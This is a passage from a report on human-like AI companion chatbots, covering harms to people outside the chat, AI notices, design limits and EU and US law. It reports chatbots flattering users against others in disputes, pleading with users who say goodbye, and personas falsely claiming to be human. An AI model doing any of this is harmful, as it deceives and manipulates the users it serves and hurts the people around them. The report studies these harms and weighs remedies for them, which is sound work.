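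Users could go further and run the whole companion at home, on a model that anyone can download. No company could then change its personality, raise its price or sell its chats, even in bankruptcy. But no company could correct it either if it pleaded with its user to stay or agreed that the neighbours were spying on him. Anyone who knew the laptop's password could still read the chats.

Portability could deepen attachment, since people may invest more in a companion they don't expect to lose. It could also make attachment less harmful by reducing the company's power over users, which comes partly from the fact that cancelling means losing the companion. If users could take the companion elsewhere, they could leave when the price rose or the privacy policy changed. They might then become more attached to the character and less dependent on the company, which would be good for some adults and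 bad for anyone trying to stop using it.

Companies could test this by giving an export option to a random half of new users, then comparing how many switch services, how many cut down their use and how they feel a year later. In the meantime, there is a good case for letting people take their records when a service closes. They could keep the conversations, like old letters, without needing a companion that still replies.

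## Costs to people other than the user

Saved conversations with an AI companion usually mention people who never signed up for the app, such as the user's sister or boss. Human-like design may harm these people, and strangers too, even when every user is satisfied. Companies have little commercial reason to prevent this harm, because the people harmed aren't customers who can cancel.

### Honest people come under suspicion

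In a 2023 essay in *The Atlantic*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett called AI systems that pass for humans online "counterfeit people" and called for laws against making them or passing them on. Counterfeit money hurts whoever accepts it, and once it is common, shopkeepers also start to doubt real notes. Dennett thought the damage to trust from counterfeit people would be enormous even if people learned to expose them, according to the extracts in Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI*. He also feared that they would talk citizens into policies against their own interests, or wear them down until they stopped paying attention. The journalist Tom Chatfield, quoted in jmason.ie's *The Problem With Counterfeit People* (2026), recalls Dennett describing their mass release as "social vandalism".

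Some readers of Daily Nous thought Dennett's argument against counterfeit people contradicted his philosophy. He had long argued that a system has beliefs to the extent that treating it as having them helps predict its behavior, so they asked what made a convincing chatbot counterfeit. Another reader answered that Dennett never thought having beliefs was enough to make something a person. The argument also doesn't depend on a theory of what minds are. Someone who thinks she is writing to a nurse in Leeds, but is writing to a chatbot, has been misled whatever is happening inside the machine. The argument applies much less to a companion chatbot labelled as AI than to systems that hide what they are.

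The clearest evidence that honest people are now doubted comes from an Indian crisis helpline on WhatsApp, where trained human counsellors wrote the replies without AI assistance. Shah, Swaminathan and colleagues (2026) analysed 75,777 of the helpline's conversations in *Are you an AI?*. The share in which the client suspected AI rose from 0.8% in June 2024 to 2.6% in March 2025. Of the 1,157 suspicious clients, 250 made clear that they wanted a human and two that they preferred an AI. One wrote, "Seriously please don't lie I don't want ai".

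Most counsellors assured the client that they were human. After that, 55% of clients became less suspicious and 28% moved on. When counsellors steered the conversation back to the client's problem instead, about half of the clients kept pressing, left or became frustrated. So an honest answer usually helped, but a typed assurance is less convincing if machines can produce it too, and the Nastia persona that claimed to be "fully flesh and blood" makes it slightly harder to believe a real counsellor.

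These figures don't show that human-like chatbots caused the suspicion. Clients became doubtful when replies were repetitive, impersonal or slow, or didn't answer their questions, but a busy person following a script can also reply that way. The helpline also opened many conversations with automated messages, and some clients may have been reacting to those. Even in the last month, more than 97% of conversations contained no sign of suspicion.

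Experiments suggest that such doubts often fall on the wrong people. *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026) summarises one in which readers trusted Airbnb hosts less when their profiles were labelled as written with AI, although people had written every profile. In six later experiments, more than 4,600 participants couldn't reliably tell AI-written self-descriptions from human ones. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) describes a "Replicant Effect", in which people trust AI-written content less when they believe it is mixed in with human work. This can put any author on Amazon under suspicion. In the Turing tests described earlier, every interrogator who picked GPT-4.5 as the human also took a real person for the machine.

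Suspicion doesn't reliably protect people from AI posing as human. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) reports a week-long experiment on romance scams in which participants exchanged messages with both a human operator and a language model posing as human. They trusted the model more and sent it most of their messages.

### The other person in a quarrel

A chatbot can harm someone outside the conversation by siding with the user against them. For example, a user describes a quarrel with a friend from their own point of view, the chatbot approves of what the user did, and the user never apologizes to the friend.

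*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 language models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The researchers also gave the models posts from a Reddit forum where people ask strangers whether they have behaved badly. When the forum had decided the writer was in the wrong, the models still took the writer's side in 51% of cases.

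The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in total. In two of them, participants imagined being in one of these disputes and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. The approving replies made people more convinced that they were right and less willing to apologise, make amends or change their behaviour. Their willingness was 28% and 21% lower in the imagined disputes and 10% lower in the real ones. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 50% of those who had read approving replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others.

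Seeming human made no difference to these results. In one experiment, half of the participants read a warm, informal reply and half read a neutral, machine-like one, and approval had the same effect in both styles. In another, participants who were told that a person had written the reply trusted it more, but it didn't influence their judgement of the dispute any more than the same reply labelled as AI. A company could therefore remove every friendly phrase without removing the harm. Human-like design contributes to the harm only indirectly, if training a model to be warm also makes it more agreeable, as the experiments on warmth suggest it can.

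The comparison in these experiments also exaggerates the effect of ordinary sycophancy, because the alternative to the approving chatbot was a disapproving one rather than a neutral one. In their 2025 preprint, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues report telling the disapproving chatbot to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Some of the difference may therefore come from people giving in to criticism. The real conflicts were also deliberately ambiguous, so some of those people may have had nothing to apologise for.

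Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, compared a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one given the same instructions about tone. By the end of their three-week trial with 1,364 people, users of the sycophantic version were slightly less satisfied with their real social interactions than users of the neutral version, at 5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale. They spent as much time with other people as the neutral group did, but felt almost as well understood by the chatbot as by the people in their lives, which may explain the lower satisfaction. In a separate experiment, one conversation with the sycophantic version led people to expect that a friend, partner or relative would take slightly more effort to understand them.

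These results support the worry that an always agreeable partner raises expectations that people can't meet. But the satisfaction measure was exploratory, and a further study with 1,099 people found that one sycophantic conversation did not make users blame the other person more or consider their point of view less. Both teams also relied on what users reported or wrote, without asking the other people involved whether anything had changed.

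### Treating people as less human

Kim and McGill (2024), in *AI-induced dehumanization*, tested whether seeing more humanity in machines leads people to see less of it in one another. They explain this effect by "assimilation", in which people's judgements of two things that seem alike move closer together. People think more highly of a machine that appears to have feelings but still rank it below a person, so their view of people drops slightly towards their view of the machine.

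In the first experiment, 195 people watched a video of Atlas, a two-legged robot, either dancing or doing parkour. Those who saw it dance attributed more mind to it. They also showed more support for replacing factory workers' meals with shakes, housing workers in tiny capsule rooms and tracking their movements with wristbands. Their support averaged 3.04 on a seven-point scale, compared with 2.64 in the parkour group, so both groups were mostly opposed.

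Another experiment measured assimilation directly. In it, 280 people read an article claiming that AI was either very good or quite poor at responding to emotions, then placed AI and an average person on a scale from 0 (an object with no intelligence) to 100 (a fully mature human). Reading about emotionally skilled AI raised AI's average position from 27 to 41 and lowered the average person's from 83 to 78. Just after reading about harsh conditions in Amazon's warehouses, these readers were also more likely to choose an Amazon gift card over a Costco one as a possible prize.

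An AI therapist that responded to subtle emotions led people to rate others as less human, but a program that made sophisticated medical diagnoses did not, so intelligence alone didn't cause the effect. When the researchers added that Atlas had X-ray and infrared vision, the effect reversed, and people who had watched the robot dance rated others as more human than those who had watched it do parkour. That fits assimilation, since people stop using the robot as a guide to humans once it is obviously a different kind of thing.

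The effects were small, and Kim and McGill measured them within minutes. Participants watched a robot or read about AI but never talked to a chatbot. A year with an AI companion could strengthen the effects, or the novelty could wear off, as it seems to have done with desktop computers.

Other researchers have found evidence for parts of the process. Stanley and Kay (2024), in *Dissociations between animalistic and mechanistic dehumanization in the context of labor exploitation*, found that people object less to the exploitation of workers who seem to lack emotion and warmth. Herak, Kervyn and Thomson, in *Pairing People with Products*, found that viewers rated a person in an advertisement less favourably when the person appeared beside an object and the viewers focused on the object. *Blurring the Boundary between Consumers and Consumption Objects* reports that people who anthropomorphise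 more also tend to dehumanise others more. This finding is a correlation, so a third trait could explain both tendencies.

### Gendered and servile personas

Gender, like a name or a voice, is a cue that can make a system seem human. Critics object to the roles designers assign along with it. A helper with a woman's name and voice repeats an old stereotype about women if it is always available, never refuses and stays cheerful when insulted.

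Some companies make the stereotype part of the product. In an opinion piece in Western News, Mark Daley and Carson Johnston describe Ani, a sexualised anime girlfriend that Elon Musk's company xAI added to its Grok chatbot in 2025. xAI then added a boyfriend persona based on *Twilight* and *Fifty Shades of Grey*, extending the stereotyping to men. Daley and Johnston add that some users abuse chatbots as if they were humiliating a person.

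Critics fear that people who get used to ordering a female assistant around will treat real women the same way. They have arguments for this but no direct evidence. Kim and McGill's experiments suggest one way it could happen, but they didn't vary the machine's gender, and people who insult a chatbot may still be polite to women. Researchers could test the idea by giving people the same assistant with a woman's, a man's or a neutral voice for several months, then observing how they respond when a human assistant makes a mistake.

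A woman can reasonably object to a product that presents obedience as feminine, as she might object to an advertisement that did so, without showing that it changed how anyone behaved. Her objection is to what the company is expressing, and it applies to Ani.

### "The bot decided"

When an AI persona with a name and a personality gives someone harmful advice, people can easily talk as though the persona were to blame, even though it can't pay compensation or redesign itself. Freire and colleagues warn that expressions such as "the AI decided" hide decisions made by people, and blur the responsibility of the developer, the business that uses the system and the staff who operate it. This harms anyone who needs one of them to put things right.

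Most of the discussion of these costs is argument, but there is some evidence that wording matters. Freire and colleagues cite research by Petersen and Almor, who found that whether an AI system was presented as an agent or an instrument affected how people divided responsibility for a harm between the system and its creators.

At least one company has tried something close to this defence. After Air Canada's website chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about bereavement fares, the airline suggested, in effect, that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected that argument and ordered the airline to pay.

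The lawsuits described earlier suggest that companies can't easily shift blame to a persona in court, since families and states sued the companies, not the characters. Shifting blame to a persona may matter more in everyday disputes that never reach a lawyer. A customer who reads that "Emma" can't approve a refund may not realise that a manager wrote the refund rule and could change it.

### How strong the evidence is

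Ferrario and colleagues found that ethical research on human-like chatbots focuses on risks and includes little empirical work. The table therefore separates evidence that a cost exists from evidence that human-like design causes it, and its grades are judgements.

| Cost | Evidence that it happens | Evidence that human-like design causes it |
|---|---|---|
| Users become less willing to repair a quarrel | Good for what people intend after one exchange, weak for lasting change | Weak. Approval had the same effect in a machine-like style |
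| Honest people come under suspicion | Fair. Suspicion rose on one helpline, and readers penalise text they think AI wrote | Mixed. A persona helps a machine pass as human, but fluent text alone can raise doubts |
| People see others as less human | Fair for small, immediate effects | The best of the five, because experiments varied how emotional the machine seemed |
| Responsibility shifts to the persona | Limited. Wording affects blame, but claimants still sue companies | Mostly argument |
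| Gendered personas reinforce stereotypes | The personas exist, but their effect on behaviour rests on argument alone | Argument alone |

The best-supported harm is therefore a poor reason to make chatbots less human-like, since an impersonal chatbot that always agreed with its users could do the same damage. Dehumanisation would be a better reason, but nobody yet knows whether the effect lasts after the experiment ends.

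### The comparison with earlier media

A common reply to these worries is that people have had similar ones about every new medium. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates complains that written words seem to understand what they say but give the same answer to every question. Later critics worried about novels, the telephone and television. Most societies adapted, and people might also get used to chatbots.

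The comparison is strongest for stereotypes and responsibility. Films and advertisements showed obliging women long before Ani, although viewers couldn't give them orders. Companies also blamed "the computer" for their mistakes decades before chatbots had names.

The comparison with older media works less well for quarrels. A novel may flatter its readers, but it can't tell one of them that she was right to shout at her sister. Socrates' complaint that writing can't answer questions doesn't apply to chatbots, and their answers made participants in a study by Cheng and colleagues less willing to apologise.

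The comparison is weakest for counterfeit people. Strangers on the internet could always lie about their age or name, but as Public Citizen points out, anyone online could at least assume they were talking to a person. Human impostors also had to type every message, which limited how many people they could deceive at once.

People can adapt to AI systems that pass as human, but adapting has its own drawbacks. Many people deal with nuisance calls by ignoring unknown numbers, so they can miss an important call, such as one from a hospital. Similarly, if people start doubting every stranger who writes to them, they will protect themselves partly in a way that harms honest strangers.

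## What notices, design limits and laws can do

People would have less reason to doubt honest strangers if every machine had to identify itself. Such notices address what users believe. Other remedies address the human-like cues, the pressure a system puts on people to stay, or how its maker earns money. Suppose a companion chatbot greets a returning user with "I missed you". A legislature could require a label identifying it as software, forbid the line, forbid messages pleading with the user to stay, or make the company pay for harm that attachment causes. A company could obey any one of these rules and still do what the other three would prevent.

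### Telling users that it is a machine

An AI notice is a statement that the user is talking to a machine. It corrects only the mistaken belief that a human is typing. That belief is nearly the whole problem with "Emma", the furniture shop's unlabelled sales bot. But a user who already knows that a companion is software, and still thinks it loves them, learns nothing from the notice.

Even for the simpler mistake of taking a chatbot for a person, a notice works only if people see it and the chatbot doesn't contradict it. The notice at the top of Thongbue Wongbandue's chat soon scrolled out of view, and the persona then told him it was real. A rule requiring a truthful answer whenever a user sincerely asks whether a chatbot is human would probably have helped him more than another notice. Other users would lose little, because a service can give the answer outside the character's dialogue.

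Repeated reminders that a chatbot isn't human are more contentious. California and New York require them, but the public health researcher Linnea Laestadius and the media researcher Celeste Campos-Castillo argued in February 2026 that they may not protect people who knowingly seek out a chatbot, and may hurt those who are isolated. The University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* explains their reasoning. Several studies have found that people in relationships with chatbots become attached even though they know the chatbot isn't human. Many confide in it for that reason, because it won't judge them or turn other people against them. Since confiding makes people feel closer, reminding them that the chatbot isn't human might strengthen the attachment that lawmakers want to weaken.

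A reminder that a chatbot isn't a person might also sadden someone who relies on it as their main source of support. The two researchers fear that, in the most extreme case, it could lead a user to think of leaving this reality to join the chatbot. They point to a young person who expressed that wish in a final message before dying by suicide.

The claim that knowledge doesn't prevent attachment fits the month-long trial of relationship-seeking chatbots described earlier. But knowing that a chatbot isn't human is different from reading it on the screen at an emotional moment, and the two researchers ran no experiment comparing people who got reminders with people who didn't. The final message is evidence that the wish existed, but it doesn't show that a reminder prompted it. The argument also applies only to users who already know the chatbot isn't human, and the researchers accept that reminders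 can be useful in some contexts.

In one of the experiments on quarrels described earlier, labelling a reply as AI reduced people's trust in it but not its influence on them. The experiment tested a single label on a single message, so it is weak evidence of how a reminder every few hours would affect a lonely person.

Campos-Castillo and Laestadius want researchers to find the best wording for reminders and measure how they affect emotional dependence, according to Michigan State University (2026). A company could randomly assign new users of an AI companion to a single notice, an hourly one, or one delayed until the conversation is less emotional, then compare how much they confide and how lonely they feel that evening. The notices should also vary in content. Most users already know that the companion is not human, but its friendly manner makes it easy to forget facts such as "This company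 stores your messages and earns money if you subscribe."

### Taking out human-like cues

Some human-like cues would be easy to remove. Rijo reports that court documents from December 2024 listed typing indicators, programmed pauses and speech fillers such as "um" and "uh" among Character.AI's cues, and notes that none of these improves the answer. But most of what makes a chatbot seem human is in its wording, which is harder to edit.

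In *Dehumanizing Machines*, Cheng, Blodgett and colleagues (2025) asked 350 people in the United States to each read four exchanges between a user and a language model, highlight whatever seemed human in the model's replies, and rewrite the replies to seem less human. Two people worked on each of the 700 exchanges, and in about 80% of exchanges at least one person found something human-like. Of the five types listed, participants most often noticed feelings or opinions (46% of exchanges) and social skills (42%), and least often noticed claims of physical action (18%).

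The team compiled 28 kinds of edit from these rewrites and earlier papers. Many remove content that isn't needed for any task, such as a claim to have voted or to remember a past. Others make the text stiffer. Participants cut "I", "Great!", apologies and questions about the user's feelings, and one changed "I'm ready!" to "I'm prepared for input."

Several of the edits could do harm. Some participants deleted words such as "maybe" because they found them human, which can make an uncertain answer sound certain. One participant deleted a statement that the system wasn't designed to diagnose. Making a chatbot seem less human can therefore make it harder for users to judge how much to trust it, because they lose cues to be careful. Where a chatbot claimed to have been a teenager between 2008 and 2012, one participant changed this to "a young AI" in those years, which discloses that the system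 is an AI but still gives it an invented youth.

The study produced a list of wording edits but didn't test whether they change what readers believe or do. Of 11 earlier papers that proposed such edits, only five tested whether the edits made a system seem less human.

The month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues is better evidence of what reducing these cues would achieve. The versions that avoided relationship-seeking produced weaker attachment without being less helpful or worse for emotional health. But in De Freitas and colleagues' experiment, a caring companion relieved loneliness about four times as much as a formal assistant did. A law that made every chatbot formal would take away much of that relief while reducing attachment, only some of which is harmful.

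A narrower rule could target claims that the company has no evidence for, such as "I missed you", and allow other kinds of warmth. To find out what users would lose, researchers could test the same companion with and without its invented feelings and compare how much relief users get. Replika's users grieved when its maker removed a feature overnight, so a limit will hurt people least if it applies before they have grown attached.

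### Letting people leave

The simplest rule against pressuring users to stay is that the system says goodbye when the user does. Most users would probably lose little, since the line that was best at keeping people talking in the farewell experiments described earlier didn't make them expect to enjoy the conversation more. Users who want a possessive character could choose one in the settings.

A regulator could check compliance from outside the company, as De Freitas and colleagues did when they said goodbye 200 times to each of six apps. They found no manipulative replies from the wellbeing app Flourish. If an auditor finds no violations in *n* independent trials, the true rate is, with 95% confidence, below about

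3/*n*

For Flourish, that is 3/200, or 1.5%. Ruling out a rate of one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 goodbyes, which a program could send. Auditors would also need accounts with months of history, because a companion app may reply politely when a new user says goodbye but send pleading messages to a user its records describe as lonely.

Break reminders interrupt the session without changing how the system behaves. A company could run an ordinary A/B test to measure whether the reminders shorten use. They are hardest on someone who is in distress and has nobody else awake to talk to. Laestadius wants researchers to work out when to pause reminders as well as when to show them.

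A stricter rule would stop developers from rewarding a model for keeping people in conversation. In Chai's experiment, the version that retained users best had 30.3% more users active on day 30 than the version with no reward model. This suggests that giving up that version would leave the company with about 23% fewer active users on day 30 (1 − 1/1.303), though what the users would lose is unknown.

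Developers could also get around a ban on one measurement by using another. OpenAI thinks thumbs-up ratings, which don't measure how long people use the system, helped make GPT-4o sycophantic. Regulators would have to test how the finished system behaves as well as ask what its developer measured.

### Changing what pays

Liability makes a company pay for harm that it would otherwise leave to its users. In the subscription example given earlier, cutting monthly cancellations from 10% to 8% raised the value of each new subscriber by $25. If a clingy persona achieved this, liability would remove the profit only if the company expected to pay more than $25 in damages for each new subscriber. Suppose the persona seriously harmed one subscriber in 100,000. The company would break even at

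$25 × 100,000 = $2.5 million per case

That assumes everyone harmed sues and wins. If only one in ten did, the award would have to be $25 million. Liability can deter rare, grave harm if courts award large sums, but it does little about small harms to many people, because people don't sue over a lost hour of sleep. It could also make companies too cautious. They might, for instance, have their chatbots refuse to discuss suicide at all.

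A duty of loyalty would cover some of those smaller harms. Lawyers and trustees already have to put the interests of the people they serve before their own. A shopping agent under such a duty would have to show its user the $190 coat even if the shop selling the $200 one paid a commission. The maker of an AI companion would have to help a user who asked to use it less. Proving a breach would be difficult because it would require showing what the system would have recommended if the company had nothing to gain. Users might also lose free services that commissions pay for.

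Limits on advertising and data sales work more directly, since a company has less reason to get users to reveal secrets if it can't sell them or use them to choose ads. These limits again hurt people who don't pay, because advertising helps to fund free access. The Federal Trade Commission's order against WW International, described earlier, went further and made the company destroy models built with children's data, so that it couldn't keep benefiting from that data.

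The clearest legislative proposal of this type is the People-First Model Chatbot Bill, written by three American advocacy groups and endorsed by more than 70 organisations. According to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbot Developers Brace for Impending Wave of State Regulation* (2026), the bill would classify chatbots as products, set liability standards and let a state's attorney general write safety rules. Ben Winters of the Consumer Federation of America, which helped write the bill, said companies that don't sell people's data or use it to target ads "don't have anything to worry about". That seems too reassuring, since a company that does neither could still be liable for a dangerous product.

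OpenAI and Common Sense Media backed a California ballot initiative that would ban advertising aimed at children and the sale of minors' data. Critics saw it as a way to avoid stricter rules. The initiative would still change companies' incentives, but only for users under 18.

### What the European Union requires

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, bans exploiting vulnerable people. It also requires companies to make sure that people dealing directly with an AI system know it is AI, unless this is obvious to a "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect" person in the circumstances. This duty has applied since 2 August 2026, as the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) confirm.

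The exception for obvious cases is narrower than it sounds. In the draft guidelines' examples, as listed by the law firm Covington, a coding assistant available only to professional developers might qualify, and so might a character in a video game. A robot pet that imitates a real animal might not qualify. A helpdesk chatbot might not either, so "Emma" would probably need a label in Europe.

The draft also warned that notices buried in menus or shown only once might be insufficient, according to McCann FitzGerald's *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidelines on Transparency Obligations*. The final guidelines give a notice at the start of each conversation as an example of compliance. They add that users who are distressed or at risk of becoming attached may need continued reminders, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI therapy under the EU AI Act*. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo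 think reminders could hurt these same users. The guidelines aren't binding, so a company with good evidence that a particular reminder upsets people could argue for a gentler one. Without such evidence, it will probably show the reminder anyway to avoid legal risk.

Fines for breaking the notice duty can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to William Fry's *Time Running Out as AI Transparency Guidelines Published* (2026). A notice costs almost nothing to add, so even a small risk of such a fine should persuade most companies to include one. Once the notice is on the screen, a company can keep earning money from users' attachment without risking this fine.

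Since 2 February 2025, the AI Act has banned systems that exploit a person's age, disability or specific social or economic situation to distort their behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The Commission's example is a therapy chatbot that influences people with mental disabilities to buy expensive medical products. The ban covers general assistants as well as specialised products. It also applies when the distortion is only "the effect" of a system, so it covers the case, discussed earlier, of a company that exploits a weakness without anyone intending to.

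The threshold of significant harm still leaves out most of the conduct described in earlier sections. A companion that keeps an ordinary adult chatting for another minute and a half would hardly meet it, though a persona that persuaded a suicidal 14-year-old not to tell his parents might well. People who lose sleep or friends over a year fall between those cases, and a court might find it hard to decide whether their loneliness counts as a "specific social situation".

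Makers of the most capable general-purpose models have had further duties since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. They must assess large-scale risks, which may include risks to public mental health. They must also report serious harm to a person's mental or physical health when they have reason to suspect their model contributed. Regulators could learn from these reports about rare harms that a trial with 2,000 participants would miss.

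From 2 August 2028, stricter European Union safety rules will apply to some therapy chatbots that count as medical devices. An amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), came into force in July 2026. According to the explainer *Digital Omnibus on AI*, it delayed the rules for these products by 12 months without rolling back anything already in force. Whether a chatbot counts as a medical device will depend largely on how it is marketed. One that its maker intends for managing depression can be a medical device, but one intended for "well-being" is not, even if the same person uses both in the same way.

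None of the AI Act provisions described here was written mainly for companion chatbots. Negreiro and Anaç (2026), writing for the European Parliament's research service, note that companions may also fall under the Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms, and the General Data Protection Regulation. In *Ethical and Legal complexities of regulating companion chatbots*, Teo, Porsdam Mann and Jurcys argue that recent suicides and other alleged harms expose gaps in existing law, though they acknowledge reported benefits for loneliness and mental health. The EU is preparing a Digital Fairness Act, which could cover what companies owe people who trust their products emotionally.

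### What American states require

California and New York have laws specifically for AI companions. Both require companies to tell users they are dealing with a machine and to have safety protocols. California also requires audits and extra protection for minors.

California and New York define an AI companion differently. California's Senate Bill 243, which became law in October 2025, covers systems that give human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over many conversations. New York's law, in force since 5 November 2025, covers a system only if it remembers the user between sessions, asks emotional questions without prompting and keeps up a dialogue about personal matters.

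Because New York's definition is narrower, a company might escape the law altogether by stopping its chatbot from asking unprompted questions such as "How are you feeling about the divorce?" That would make the product less compelling for some users, which is presumably what the legislature wanted, but others would lose the questions they valued most, along with the safety protocol the law requires.

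Both laws exempt systems marketed for efficiency or technical assistance, so marketing seems to affect whether they apply, although Rijo concludes that a product's function decides this and its marketing does not. This exemption could leave a large gap, because the British survey described earlier found that people who turn to AI for company mostly use general assistants. Both laws also exempt customer service bots, so they wouldn't require the furniture shop to label "Emma", though ordinary consumer protection law might.

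| Rule | Status | What it mainly acts on |
|---|---|---|
| EU notice duty | Applies since 2 August 2026 | Belief |
| EU ban on exploiting vulnerability | Applies since 2 February 2025 | Pressure on users, and any profit from it, but only where significant harm is likely |
| New York's companion law | In force since 5 November 2025 | Belief, with safety protocols |
| California's SB 243 | Became law in October 2025 | Belief, with safety protocols, audits and extra protection for minors |
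| People-First Model Chatbot Bill | Proposal; lawmakers in Arizona and Vermont had introduced versions by February 2026 | Incentives |

Of the rules in the table, only the model bill directly targets the money that companies can make from what users confide, though any law with a penalty changes incentives a little. In February 2026, the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, was tracking about 70 chatbot bills. Nevada and Utah had already passed laws on using chatbots for mental health.

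### Rules that companies set for themselves

A company can adopt rules faster than a legislature, and can also reverse them faster. In the version of its ethics policy that took effect on 15 June, SAP (2026), a German maker of business software, prohibits AI systems whose goal is "deceiving or unfairly manipulating" people. If reviewers find that a project breaks this rule, the company must stop developing and selling it. Because the rule refers to a goal, it is less useful against unplanned manipulation than the EU's ban, though SAP also forbids designs with harmful effects on users.

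SAP's policy has also addressed attachment. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a study of documents collected in early 2026, quotes a clause saying that systems should not encourage users' "affection and/or empathy" and should signal clearly that any social interaction is simulated. The clause concerns what the user comes to feel, so it would allow a system to acknowledge a bad day but not to beg for comfort. SAP gives up little by adopting such a rule because people don't buy accounting software for companionship, but the maker of a companion chatbot would have to abandon its product to comply.

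Other companies' rules apply at other points in the chain. Microsoft's guidance for its Copilot assistant addresses belief by warning people against accepting incorrect answers. OpenAI's advertising policy, described earlier, keeps ads away from users who show loneliness or an unhealthy dependence on ChatGPT. This removes one way of profiting from those users, though OpenAI can still sell them subscriptions.

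Most large companies have published nothing on the subject. Saeri and colleagues searched the public documents of the world's 100 largest listed companies for 24 AI risks. Only 6% of the companies acknowledged overreliance and unsafe use, a category that includes treating AI as human and becoming emotionally dependent on it, while 41% acknowledged discrimination. These figures don't show what companies do internally, and they leave out several leading AI developers because those aren't listed on a stock exchange.

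Compulsory reporting might change companies' behaviour as well as inform the public. Saeri and colleagues cite research finding that British listed companies cut their emissions by about 8%, relative to European peers, after the government made them report emissions annually. Regulators could similarly require makers of AI companions to publish how often their product responds to a goodbye by pleading with the user to stay, or the share of users who say they want to cut down. They would first have to set a standard test, because pleas are harder to define than carbon emissions.

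### Free speech, adult choice and culture

Free-speech objections are weaker against a notice, which makes a company state a plain fact about its product, than against a ban on declarations of love, which forbids particular words even from a chatbot that an adult has asked to play Mr Rochester. If other American courts follow the *Garcia* ruling in separating an app's faults from its characters' ideas, age checks and limits on data sales will be easier to defend than rules about what a persona may express. A rule about goodbyes would be harder to classify, because it concerns words that a company may have chosen for their effect on usage.

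Companies could also object that adults don't need protection from warmth. Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Situating Vulnerability*, give several reasons why uniform limits could backfire. AI companions have supported isolated people, and a rule that suppresses empathy for everyone would remove that support. A cold system that is always available can encourage dependence too. People who can't get affection from a regulated service may switch to a downloadable model, where no company watches for signs of danger. It is unclear how many would switch, but some could do so easily.

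They don't think restricting only vulnerable groups is an easy alternative. For example, they ask which group's rules should apply to a 78-year-old who lives alone, has heart failure and is grieving for a spouse. A person can also become vulnerable within a couple of months. They make a partial exception for children, because a chatbot may shape a child's expectations of relationships without any sign of this in the conversation.

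Age limits, however, depend on reliable information. Rijo cites an analysis of 4,346 companion apps, 60% of which had store ratings that made them accessible to minors. Of 306 apps available in both major app stores, 106 were open to minors on Google's but rated 17+ on Apple's.

Xu and colleagues would instead adjust protection to the situation. A system would become more careful when a conversation showed signs such as growing exclusivity or a wish to have a suspicion confirmed, and would relax when the signs passed. This fits the evidence that harm depends on both a person's state and a feature of the design. But the company would have to monitor intimate conversations, and it has a financial interest in what it concludes. Its assessments could also be sold. When Character.AI went bankrupt, the assets for sale included risk scores for users it had flagged. Xu and colleagues want such assessments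 to expire with the situation, and a law could require companies to delete them.

Adults could also choose in advance how affectionate an AI companion will be. The companion could start with modest warmth and let them turn on declarations of love on a settings page written in the company's voice. That would respect users who enjoy the fiction, provided the persona isn't allowed to ask them for the change.

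Cultural differences make detailed rules about wording hard to apply in other countries. The list of 28 edits came from people in the United States judging English text, and deleting "I" would do little in languages such as Japanese or Spanish, where speakers often omit the pronoun. Brazilian and Japanese participants also reacted differently to human-like features in the trust experiment described earlier. Regulators could leave tone to local testing and still require a true answer to "Are you human?", since that answer is the same in every country.
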